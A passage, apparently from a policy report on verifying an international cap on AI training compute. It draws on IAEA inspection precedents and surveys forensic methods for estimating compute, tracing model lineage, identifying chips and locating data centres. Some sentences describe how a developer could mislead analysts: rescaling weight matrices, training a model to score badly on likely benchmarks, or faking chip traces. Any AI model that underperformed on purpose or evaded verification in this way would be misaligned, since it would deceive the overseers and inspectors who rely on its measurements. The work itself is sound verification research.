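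The order of the evidence made it easier for the Agency to defend its independence. An AI agency could follow the same order. It would first repeat State A's analysis of the published weights for itself and establish that State B's declaration did not match the results, and only then use State A's intelligence about a data centre. If it began with the intelligence, State B could more plausibly say that the agency was working for its rival.

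Even careful work did not protect the Agency from charges of bias. In a memorandum of April 1994, North Korea's foreign ministry (DPRK Foreign Ministry 1994) called the inconsistencies artificial and the intelligence forged. It argued that the Agency had fundamentally breached the safeguards agreement and that North Korea was therefore entitled to suspend the agreement. It also complained that the Agency had carried out more than 100 rounds of inspections in other countries without making an issue of weapons programmes there, but had called for a special inspection in North Korea after only six rounds there. The ministry did not explain the plutonium and the waste to the Agency's satisfaction.

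### The Board's finding and its effect

The Board took up the matter in closed session on 22 February 1993. The Secretariat explained the inconsistencies and showed the satellite pictures. On 25 February, the Board adopted a resolution without a vote. Using the words of paragraph 18, it decided that access to the information and the two sites was "essential and urgent", and it asked Blix to report back within a month.

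North Korea answered on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors because it was in a "state of semi-war" and the United States and South Korea had resumed a joint military exercise. Two days later, it announced that it would leave the NPT. Blix pointed out that a withdrawal takes effect only after three months and that the safeguards agreement remained in force until then. The Board repeated its demand on 18 March, again without a vote.

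On 1 April, 51 days after the formal request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found that the Agency could not verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. It reported both findings to the Security Council.

In the report on which the Board relied, Blix based the charge of non-compliance on North Korea's failure to cooperate and its denial of access. The Board did not find that North Korea had made a bomb or hidden any particular amount of plutonium. The evidence of undeclared plutonium had justified the request for access, and North Korea's refusal, which the Agency could prove from its correspondence, was then a breach in its own right.

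Negotiators of an AI agreement could copy this. If State B had a duty to give inspectors access after a valid request and refused, the agency could report a breach without proving a run above the cap. But it would have to describe the breach as a denial of access. Whether a tribunal may also infer from a refusal what a state is hiding is a separate legal question.

A state may still prefer to be condemned for refusing an inspection than to be caught by one. In May 1993 the Security Council called on North Korea to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in June but continued to reject the special inspection. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) records that in September North Korean officials told an Agency team to apologise for starting the controversy on the basis of "false information from the third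 country". They also wanted the Board to rescind its resolutions.

The following year, North Korea hastily unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history. According to an IAEA chronology, the United States and North Korea defused the crisis in October 1994 by agreeing to freeze the relevant facilities, which Agency inspectors monitored until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. By then, the Agency had still not been able to verify North Korea's initial report of May 1992.

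The procedure worked as a way of deciding whether an inspection was justified. It could not force North Korea to accept one.

### Complementary access

The Agency responded by seeking powers it could use before a dispute became so serious. In May 1997, the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state may conclude in addition to its safeguards agreement. States that do so must declare more about their nuclear activities and give inspectors wider access. According to the IAEA, the aim is to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

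The protocol calls this wider access "complementary access". The Agency can use it to make sure that a nuclear site contains no undeclared material or activities, or to resolve a question or inconsistency in what the state has reported. It does not first have to decide that its information is inadequate for its whole task. At some locations, it can make selective checks without having any particular doubt. Under Article 4, quoted in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, the Agency may not use this right to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically".

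The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice in most cases, and at least two hours for places on a site that inspectors are already visiting for certain other checks, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* notes that the Agency may give less than two hours in exceptional circumstances. The 24-hour rule also covers "any location specified by the Agency" outside the declared sites, where the main purpose is to take environmental samples, such as wipes from surfaces that may hold traces of uranium.

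When the Agency finds an inconsistency, it must normally let the state explain before requesting access. It can skip this step if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain. In an AI agreement, the same exception would let inspectors secure the training records first and hear State B's explanation afterwards.

Complementary access is close to what Britain once wanted for chemical weapons, an inspection that did not imply an accusation. Because the IAEA uses it in many countries, requesting it is less insulting than requesting a special inspection. A comparable right in an AI agreement would suit the records of a declared run, but would be harder to justify for a secret military data centre that the inspecting agency knew about only from State A.

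### Iran's undeclared sites

Iran's case tested this lower standard with evidence from an openly hostile state. In 2018, Israeli agents took a large archive of documents about Iran's past nuclear work from a warehouse in Tehran. That September, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly identified a second warehouse, in the Turquzabad district, as a store for nuclear equipment and material. Iran was then applying the Additional Protocol provisionally under its 2015 nuclear deal with world powers.

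The Agency tested the Israeli claim instead of adopting it. In February 2019 its inspectors took samples at Turquzabad, a site Iran had never declared, and found particles of processed uranium. The particles did not show how much uranium had been there, but the Agency could now question Iran on the basis of its own laboratory results rather than a foreign government's allegation.

In January 2020, the Agency requested access to two more places, near Varamin and Marivan. Iran refused, saying it was not obliged to answer allegations about past activities when those allegations were based on intelligence material. The Board called on Iran in June to cooperate, and Iran let the inspectors in that August and September after an agreement with the Director General, Rafael Grossi. The Agency had a right to access on 24 hours' notice, but getting it took about seven months. The samples from both places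 also contained processed uranium.

Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, which was easy because Iran had never ratified it. The Agency kept asking about the particles under the basic safeguards agreement. In May 2025, it concluded that Varamin, Marivan and a third site, Lavisan-Shian, had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. On 12 June, the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. The resolution passed by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions.

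Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed Iranian nuclear facilities. Iran then restricted cooperation with the Agency, and in November 2025 the Board was still demanding information about Iran's enriched uranium and access to the damaged sites. Inspectors could no longer check the uranium, which had become a much more urgent issue than the old particles.

Iran's case supports a low evidence threshold for a visit. If the Agency had required proof of undeclared uranium before going to Turquzabad, it could not have obtained that proof. The visit allowed it to test Israel's claim without trusting Israel. But the right to visit was in an optional supplement, which a state can abandon when the questions become uncomfortable. An AI agreement would do better to put that right in the main text.

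### Syria's destroyed building

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The following April, the United States said the building had been a nearly complete nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. By then, Syria had cleared the remains and put up another building. Syria had a safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, so the IAEA could not demand complementary access.

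Syria allowed inspectors to visit Dair Alzour once, in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, which Syria attributed to the Israeli missiles. The Agency considered this unlikely and asked to return, and to visit three other places that might have been connected with the building. Syria did not grant this access for years. This seems to meet the adequacy test easily, but the Agency never requested a special inspection.

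The IAEA's reluctance to request a special inspection in Syria is understandable given the North Korean case. Syria had already declined less formal requests and would probably have rejected a special inspection too, and the Agency could not force it to comply. The building that had held the most important evidence no longer existed. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the Director General, had also criticised Israel for bombing the site and the United States for sharing its information only after inspectors could no longer examine the building intact. These considerations explain the decision better than any lack of grounds for suspicion, though how much weight each carried inside the Agency can only be inferred.

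The Agency also reached a conclusion without a special inspection. In May 2011, it used the available images, the features of the site and other information to judge that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The next month, the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. The Board has 35 members, so the finding would have failed if it had needed a majority of all members. A request for a special inspection might have divided the Board just as badly.

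The best argument for requesting a special inspection anyway comes from samples the Agency took at the three related places in 2024. It reported in September 2025 that those from one place contained processed uranium particles, so at least one of the places had kept some evidence for well over a decade after the bombing. Syria might still have refused a request in 2008, but it would then have been refusing access to a place that held evidence.

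## Estimating training compute from the weights

The IAEA could test North Korea's declaration because a given history of reprocessing leaves predictable amounts of plutonium and waste. A model's finished weights have no comparably predictable relationship to the length of its training, so State A has to infer how much text the developer trained the model on. Most of the uncertainty in a forensic compute estimate comes from that inference.

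### Parameters and tokens

Researchers write the rule of six operations per parameter per token as

C = 6ND

where C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it processes during training. The six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from the token takes about four more, because the training software then works backwards through the model and has to calculate two sets of derivatives, each at roughly the cost of the forward run.

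The formula leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) puts attention's share of total compute at usually less than 10% for the models it covers, but this share grows with the length of the texts.

Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DatologyAI's *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026) describes Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. For 13 billion parameters and the model's 17 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.3 x 10^24 FLOP. An analyst who mistakenly entered all 400 billion parameters would get a figure about thirty times too high. State A can't make that mistake because State B's model is dense.

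The number of tokens is harder to establish. Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 x 10^23 FLOP. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size, on 36 trillion tokens, or 1.7 x 10^24 FLOP. A cap of 10^24 FLOP falls between the two, and an inspector could not tell from their parameter counts which model exceeded it.

Researchers usually get D from the developer. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the training emissions of published models, takes its figures from model cards, repository documentation and papers. State A suspects that State B's figures are false, so it can't rely on them.

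### Working back from performance

Models generally improve with more training, so an analyst can measure how good a model is and ask how much training that would have taken. The usual measure is loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a widely used scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

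L is the loss, E is the part that no amount of training removes, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The constants A, B, α and β have to be fitted to models whose history is known. An analyst who has them can rearrange the equation to find D:

D = (B / (L − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

D is hard to infer from the loss because it has little effect once a small model has been trained on trillions of tokens. If β is 0.3 and the last term contributes 0.07 to a loss of 1.9, for example, doubling the training tokens lowers the loss by about 0.013, or less than 1%. A 1% error in the loss would therefore change the inferred number of tokens by a factor of two or three.

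Developers make good predictions with scaling laws, but they predict performance from compute, and they know their own data and methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained small models with between 6 x 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and used them to forecast the flagship's benchmark scores. State A would have only the flagship, without the small models used to make the forecast.

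Estimation is more likely to succeed if the developer has published related models with a known history. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to data from 485 models. They found that one model with the same architecture, combined with constants borrowed from other families, was often enough to predict how a target model would behave. But results varied considerably with the random seed, and predictions improved substantially when the researchers included checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), which a developer with something to hide would not publish. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking whether checkpoints fit a scaling law, but as a test of records that the developer hands over.

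Benchmark scores are easier to obtain than comparable losses but less informative about compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models on a general knowledge and reasoning test. They estimate that doubling compute raises a score of 50% to only about 56%. After allowing for developer and release period, they still found that models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th. On a mathematics test, the ratio was 186.

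If the differences behind the 41-fold gap are lognormal, the 90% range for compute inferred from a score extends by a factor of about eleven in each direction. For an estimate of 1.2 x 10^24 FLOP, the range would be about 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. According to the same analysis, compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but an 8-billion-parameter model is far from the frontier.

State A could ask more narrowly whether any model with the declared compute has ever scored this well. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model checkpoints to estimate the highest scores normally expected for a given amount of pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Boundaries fitted to older models held for newer ones on four of six tasks, with errors below 2%, but the boundary in mathematics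 kept rising. A score well above the boundary for 5 x 10^23 FLOP would be a good reason to ask State B about it.

A high benchmark score alone would be a poor reason to accuse State B of hiding a large training run. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 94% on AIME 2026, a difficult competition, after an estimated 1.71 x 10^21 FLOP of training, excluding reinforcement learning. Models that match it used between ten and a thousand times as much compute. An analyst working from the score alone could therefore have accused the developers of hiding a large run, although by their own estimate they were below the threshold for declaring one.

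Better data can have a similar effect even when a model isn't narrowly specialised. DatologyAI reports that careful selection of training text let its models match strong public ones on multilingual tests while using 4 to 10 times less compute. Methods also improve over time. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. An analyst who calibrates on models from two years earlier therefore has to correct for an eightfold change, though the correct factor could be from about 3 to 28.

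### What the model has memorised

A model tends to predict documents from its training data slightly better than other documents. Membership inference tests use this difference to guess whether a particular text was in the training data. In principle, State A could test a large sample of web pages, estimate what share the developer had used, and apply that share to the whole web.

The amount a model has memorised can indicate how much text it was trained on if the dataset is small. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that a model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Beyond that limit, it memorises less about individual texts and learns more about general patterns. State B's model could store about 3.6 gigabytes, but its training text runs to several thousand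 gigabytes. It would reach the limit early in both the declared run and the one State A suspects, so the amount memorised would do little to distinguish them.

Morris and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts how well membership tests work, and checked it on models with 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Most predictions were close, but in one case the formula predicted a score of 0.75 and the test achieved 0.66 (guessing scores 0.5). The formula predicts that ordinary tests do no better than guessing above about 100 tokens per parameter. State B's declaration implies about 1,300 tokens per parameter and 25 trillion tokens would imply about 3,100, so the test would fail equally in both cases.

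Stronger tests compare the suspect model with many reference models trained on known samples of the same data. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) used 128 reference models for its main experiments, many of which involved models with only 140 million parameters. State A does not have State B's training data, and it would have to exceed the cap 128 times to train that many reference models at the scale of a suspected 1.2 x 10^24 FLOP run.

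Even a perfect inventory of the training text would not give D, because developers can train on the same text repeatedly. In the small experiments of *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the best number of passes was around 16 when the ratio of parameters to tokens stayed fixed. With two trillion distinct tokens, D could be two trillion or more than thirty trillion.

Other memorisation tests estimate a model's parameter count, not its training compute. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimate the count from the texts and obscure facts a model can recall. That is useful when a developer keeps the weights secret, but State A has the weights file and can count the parameters directly.

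### Statistics of the weights

Training also changes the values of the weights. Analysts often describe a matrix of weights by its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix amplifies different patterns in its input. If these changed steadily during training, analysts could use them to estimate how long a model had been trained.

*Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 2,000 image models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. From these matrices, the researchers predicted the number of training images with an average error of 0.36 images. This is the most impressive result for recovering dataset size, but it covers small image collections, and the additional matrices contain only the effects of the fine-tuning, whereas pretraining a language model changes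 all the weights over trillions of tokens.

The evidence from language models is discouraging. *Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026) compared one-billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion, 100 billion, 400 billion and 4 trillion tokens. Two common measures of the size of the weight matrices rose until about 100 billion tokens and then fell, so the same value can correspond to two very different amounts of training. Further training on mathematics, code or other specialised text barely changed the matrices' singular values. That training used at most 50 billion tokens, though, and several trillion might have a clearer effect.

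Training choices that don't affect compute can also change the statistics. One is batch size, the amount of data the software processes before it adjusts the weights. In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025), reducing the batch size changed the distribution of singular values from one close to random to one with many extreme values. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) reports on two models that used the same compute by the 6ND formula, since both had 170 million parameters and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. A statistic describing activity in the final layer was 1.93 for the model whose weights were adjusted 20,000 times and 7.24 for the one whose weights were adjusted 200,000 times.

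Weight statistics predict a model's quality better than they predict its training compute. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) proposes a theoretical explanation for the connection, and *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) cites work that predicts a network's accuracy from simple statistics of its layers. But an analyst who has inferred quality from the weights must still estimate compute from quality, with all the difficulties that Mertens and colleagues found.

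### No method has passed the relevant test

No one appears to have published a test that recovers the number of pretraining tokens from the final weights of a large modern language model with a known error rate. No method has therefore been validated at frontier scale, or against a developer trying to mislead the analyst.

A developer may be able to mislead the analyst quite easily. In many language models, the output of one matrix passes through a multiplication before reaching a second matrix. A developer can double some rows of the first matrix and halve the matching columns of the second, which would change the singular values of both without changing anything the model writes. A developer could also train the model to do badly on the benchmarks State A is likely to use, or publish a cut-down version and keep the original.

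State A's estimate could still be useful if several methods agreed and the gap between estimated and declared compute were large. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 200 trillion tokens might differ from one trained on a declared 10 trillion in ways that ordinary differences in training recipe can't explain. A twofold or threefold gap, as in this dispute, is much harder to establish.

### Reinforcement learning

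Developers now commonly follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is trained to repeat what succeeds. The model generates much of its own training material, so D no longer means the amount of text the developer collected. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, and training on it takes about 6N more. For State B's model, 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning would be enough to generate and train on about 1.6 trillion tokens if the developer used every token generated, and fewer if it discarded many.

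Reinforcement learning can take up a substantial share of training compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play chess and looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. We can't infer the share State B's developer used from chess models this small. But if it was 32%, a pretraining run of 8 x 10^23 FLOP would imply a total of about 1.2 x 10^24, and inspectors who counted only the pretraining tokens would miss the violation even if their count was accurate.

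Reinforcement learning can also make State A overestimate pretraining compute, because it raises scores on reasoning tests. A forensic report should therefore give separate figures for pretraining and later training, and the agreement should say whether the operations used to generate attempts count towards the cap.

### Innocent explanations and lineage tests

If the evidence suggests that State B's model received far more training than State B declared, the report must still rule out several explanations that do not involve an illegal run.

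In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student can become much better than its own training compute would suggest. If the teacher was published before the agreement, it is possible that nobody broke the compute cap. If State B's developer trained the teacher secretly, the violation is the teacher's training, and the published student is at most a clue to it.

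The developer may also have started from somebody else's weights, in which case State A's estimate includes training that the developer never did. If the developer took an older 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens and trained it on 10 trillion more, State A could correctly infer 25 trillion tokens in total, while State B could correctly report about 5 x 10^23 FLOP for the developer's run. That run would still break the lower limit that MIRI's draft sets for further training of older models, but State A alleged a different violation.

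Lineage tests can detect this, much more reliably than any way of counting tokens. A network's internal units have no natural order. If two models started from different random values, similar units will be in the same positions only by chance, whereas a fine-tuned model normally keeps its ancestor's order. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test by shuffling one model's units many times and checking whether the original order matched the other model unusually well.

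They tested the method on all 210 pairs among 21 models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had received 750 billion tokens of further training, 37.5% of the amount used in its ancestor's original training. The figure would be 67% in the imagined case, so the result is encouraging but does not establish that the method would work there.

A developer can defeat the basic test by shuffling the units before publication. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that first matches up similar units. It also works when the two models have different architectures. It identified which layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model Meta had cut down to make smaller models. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) reports similar success with a cut-down Llama model and with a mixture of experts that its developer had built from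 a smaller dense model.

Analysts should be careful with vaguer resemblances, because two models can look alike when one company used the same training recipe twice, even if neither inherited the other's weights. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models. They tested a fingerprint based on how widely the weights vary in each layer, the approach of *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025). It did not cleanly separate independently trained models from models of different sizes in the same series, though their own measure did better.

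*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) suggests using kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values the weights contain, to tell which of two related models came first. Kurtosis tends to rise during general training and fall during specialisation, so the analyst needs to know which kind of training took place.

Lineage tests require the ancestor's weights, so a negative result against every published model does not rule out an unpublished ancestor. It also does not rule out distillation, because Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher, since the student starts from its own random values. Ruling out distillation takes other evidence, such as how similar the models' mistakes are, or the developer's training data.

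The remaining explanation is that the developer trained the model before the rule took effect. Weights don't reliably show when a model was trained. If the model can describe events after that date, at least some training happened later, but it may have been a small update to an old model. A model that can't describe such events may still have been trained later, on old text. A copy of the exact file archived before the rule took effect would settle the question in State B's favour.

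### The estimate for State B's model

Suppose State A's laboratory infers 25 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6 x (8 x 10^9) x (25 x 10^12) = 1.2 x 10^24 FLOP, which is 20% over the cap. The laboratory reports a 90% range of 6 x 10^23 to 2.4 x 10^24 FLOP, a factor of two either way. Assuming this accuracy is generous, since no published method has shown it on a model like this.

If the errors are lognormal, the laboratory's estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, so one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is ln 2 / 1.645, or 0.42. The cap is ln 1.2, or 0.18, below the central estimate. This is 0.43 standard deviations, so the probability that training exceeded the cap is about 67%. The same calculation gives a probability of about 98% that training took more than the declared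 5 x 10^23.

| 90% range around 1.2 x 10^24 FLOP | Probability above the cap | Probability above State B's declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 either way | 67% | 98% |
| Factor of 4 either way | 59% | 85% |
| Factor of 11 either way (a benchmark score alone) | 55% | 73% |

With the narrowest range, State A has strong evidence that the declaration was wrong but weak evidence that the run was illegal. It would need a central estimate of 2 x 10^24 FLOP, or about 42 trillion tokens, to be 95% confident that the run exceeded the cap. These percentages do not factor in how often developers cheat, and they hold only if the laboratory has already excluded inheritance and the other innocent explanations.

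### What a forensic report should contain

The report should begin with a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses hashes to establish which model an auditor is checking. Without a hash, State B could replace the download and truthfully say that State A's results did not match the published model.

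The laboratory should describe its method in enough detail for State B's own experts to run it, including the code, the benchmarks, the value of N, the reference models and every correction for data quality or date. It should choose the method before it sees the result, since an analyst with a dozen plausible scaling laws can probably find one that puts the model over the cap. It should also list each innocent explanation, how it tested that explanation and what the test could have missed.

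The error range has to come from trials on models whose training history is known, preferably with the true token counts hidden from the analysts. Several developers publish suitable models. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that each model in the Pythia family has 154 public checkpoints, and it lists several other collections. But checkpoints from one run are not independent trials, and errors measured on partly trained models may not apply to finished ones.

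Good matches for the disputed model are scarce. The OLMo 2 models that Borodin and colleagues used include one with 32 billion parameters, trained on 6 trillion tokens. That is about 1.2 x 10^24 FLOP, but fewer than 200 tokens per parameter. The one-billion-parameter version has about 4,000 tokens per parameter, close to the 3,100 that State A suspects, but its training took only 2.4 x 10^22 FLOP. A laboratory that tested its method on both would still have to guess how well it works on a model with the larger one's compute and the smaller one's ratio of tokens to parameters. Negotiators should collect weights and verified training records from existing large models before the cap takes effect, because nobody may train new test models above it afterward.

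Finally, a second laboratory, ideally one that neither state controls, should repeat the work from the same file. If it reruns the same code with the same reference models, it will catch mistakes in execution but reproduce any bias in the method. It should therefore also make its own estimate with different reference models, and the report should give both results even if only one is above the cap.

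## Linking the model to the facility where it was trained

Even if State A's laboratory is right that training took 1.2 x 10^24 FLOP, State A can't yet send inspectors. A request modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention has to include the site's perimeter on a map, and the weights don't record where the model was trained. State A has to work out who trained the model, which chips the developer could use, and which building held them.

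### From the file to the developer

The name on the download page is good evidence of who trained the model in this case, because State B has declared the run and nobody disputes who published the model. But a contractor or a state laboratory could have done part of the training and then handed over the partly trained model. Lineage tests would miss this if that earlier version was never published.

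The weights may contain another clue to their origin. Before training, software fills the weights with random-looking numbers from a generator, which starts from a number called a seed. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, recovered the same seed from two DeepSeek models released 16 months apart, as Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. A shared seed suggests that one team reused its code, but unrelated developers may choose the same number, so a match can only support other evidence.

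### What the weights reveal about the chips

DePue was mainly interested in the chips. He reports in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs, November 2026) that six recent models from four Chinese companies carry traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. Earlier models from the same companies match the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

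DePue's method works because the software splits the task of filling in the model's starting values among parallel workers, whose number depends on how many processor cores the chip has. In his simplified example, if 48 workers share the task, the first worker's numbers go in positions 1, 49 and 97. If 40 share it, the same numbers go in positions 1, 41 and 81. Training leaves some starting values almost unchanged, such as those for symbols that never occur in the training text. An analyst who finds a seed and a number of workers that reproduce these values has identified the type of chip that created them.

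A Blackwell chip reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of one DeepSeek model's weights bit for bit, while an H100 did not reproduce them, according to Kasanmascheff. The method also agreed with developers' hardware disclosures for all 24 models that had them. However, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips by mid-November, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*.

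State A would learn less from this than it needs. The traces show which type of chip created the starting values, but a developer can create those values on one machine and train on another. The traces don't distinguish an H100 from an H200, let alone one H100 from another. Unemployment Labs states that they do not show where the chips were or how the company got access to them. A developer who knew about the test could also create the starting values on a different type of chip, either to hide the real one or to point investigators to the wrong one.

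Other research on hardware traces doesn't help locate the training facility either. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) shows that training on different types of chip can produce models with about the same accuracy but very different predictions. State A could exploit this only by repeating the training with State B's data and code. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes small calculation errors that identify a type of chip but not an individual one. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) and *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) infer from a model's behaviour which hardware is running it. State A runs the published file on its own chips, so these methods would identify only State A's hardware.

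Chip type can still narrow the list of possible facilities. If the traces match Blackwell and only three data centres in State B have Blackwell chips, State A knows where to look first. If that type of chip went on sale after the cap took effect, the traces also suggest that the run began after that date. They may even show that the model was built from an older one. DePue found that one Moonshot AI model consisted mostly of weights from the Hopper era, with a small part that matched Blackwell.

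In February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, which were "likely" at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew, and expected DeepSeek to remove the technical signs of the chips (The Straits Times, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*). The Chinese foreign ministry said it was not aware of the circumstances (The Telegraph India, same headline). DeepSeek released two models in April, and DePue later found Blackwell traces in both. His work supports the claim about the chips, but the claim about Inner Mongolia still depends on the unnamed official.

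### How many chips the run needed

State A can also estimate the size of the site it is looking for. An H100 doing 4 x 10^14 useful operations per second performs about 3.5 x 10^19 in a day. A run of 1.2 x 10^24 FLOP takes about 35,000 chip-days, which could mean 350 chips for 100 days, 1,000 chips for 35 days, or 100 chips for most of a year. At about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, 350 chips draw roughly 0.45 megawatts (MW).

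The chip speed used here is an assumption. Scher and colleagues' figures for 16 H100s imply about 10^15 operations per second per chip, and at that rate about 135 chips would be enough. At the slower speed assumed here, the laboratory's error range of 6 x 10^23 to 2.4 x 10^24 FLOP corresponds to about 175 to 700 chips running for 100 days.

DePue made the same kind of calculation for DeepSeek-V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips. The company had disclosed 2,048. But his range for Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much wider, from 1,000 to 8,000. He can't confirm his assumptions from the weights and isn't confident in the estimates, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

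### What outsiders can detect

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well outsiders can find data centres of different sizes. Its figure of about 1 kilowatt per chip is slightly lower than the one above. The table combines its findings with the compute each site could deliver in 100 days.

| H100s | Compute in 100 days | Power | What the site looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
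| 100 | 3.5 x 10^23 FLOP | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 3.5 x 10^24 FLOP | 1 MW | A building with chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 3.5 x 10^25 FLOP | 10 MW | A fairly small building with unusually large cooling equipment |
| 100,000 | 3.5 x 10^26 FLOP | 100 MW | A very large installation that is difficult to conceal |

Satellite images work well for finding data centres down to about 10 MW. A site with 10,000 chips can fit into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that normally serve much bigger buildings. One researcher's automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. State A is looking for a 0.45 MW site, which would be smaller than any of these. Aircraft take sharper pictures, but these would show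 the same ordinary exterior, and State B can close its airspace.

Electricity records might reveal a load that stays the same day and night. A utility would notice a 10 MW load but could not easily tell whether it came from a data centre, a cryptocurrency mine or a factory. A 0.45 MW load would resemble that of a cold store or a supermarket with a lot of refrigeration. The records also belong to State B's utilities, and an operator can keep its load out of them by generating its own power.

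Intelligence on purchases is more useful for identifying the owners of chips than the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. State A is looking for a cluster of only 350 chips, which sales records alone could easily miss.

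Intercepted communications are unlikely to help, because the heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Seismic and acoustic sensors can detect cooling machinery, even underground, but they have to be placed near the building, so they can confirm a suspected site but can't search a whole country. An insider might know the address, but State A can't count on having one.

A run a hundred times larger would be much easier for State A to trace to a facility. It would take 35,000 chips for 100 days and draw about 45 MW. State A could probably find the building in satellite images unless State B had made a serious effort to hide it. Burying the power lines would take a long time, and the work would be visible from space. The candidates would also be few enough to check one by one, since an older estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide.

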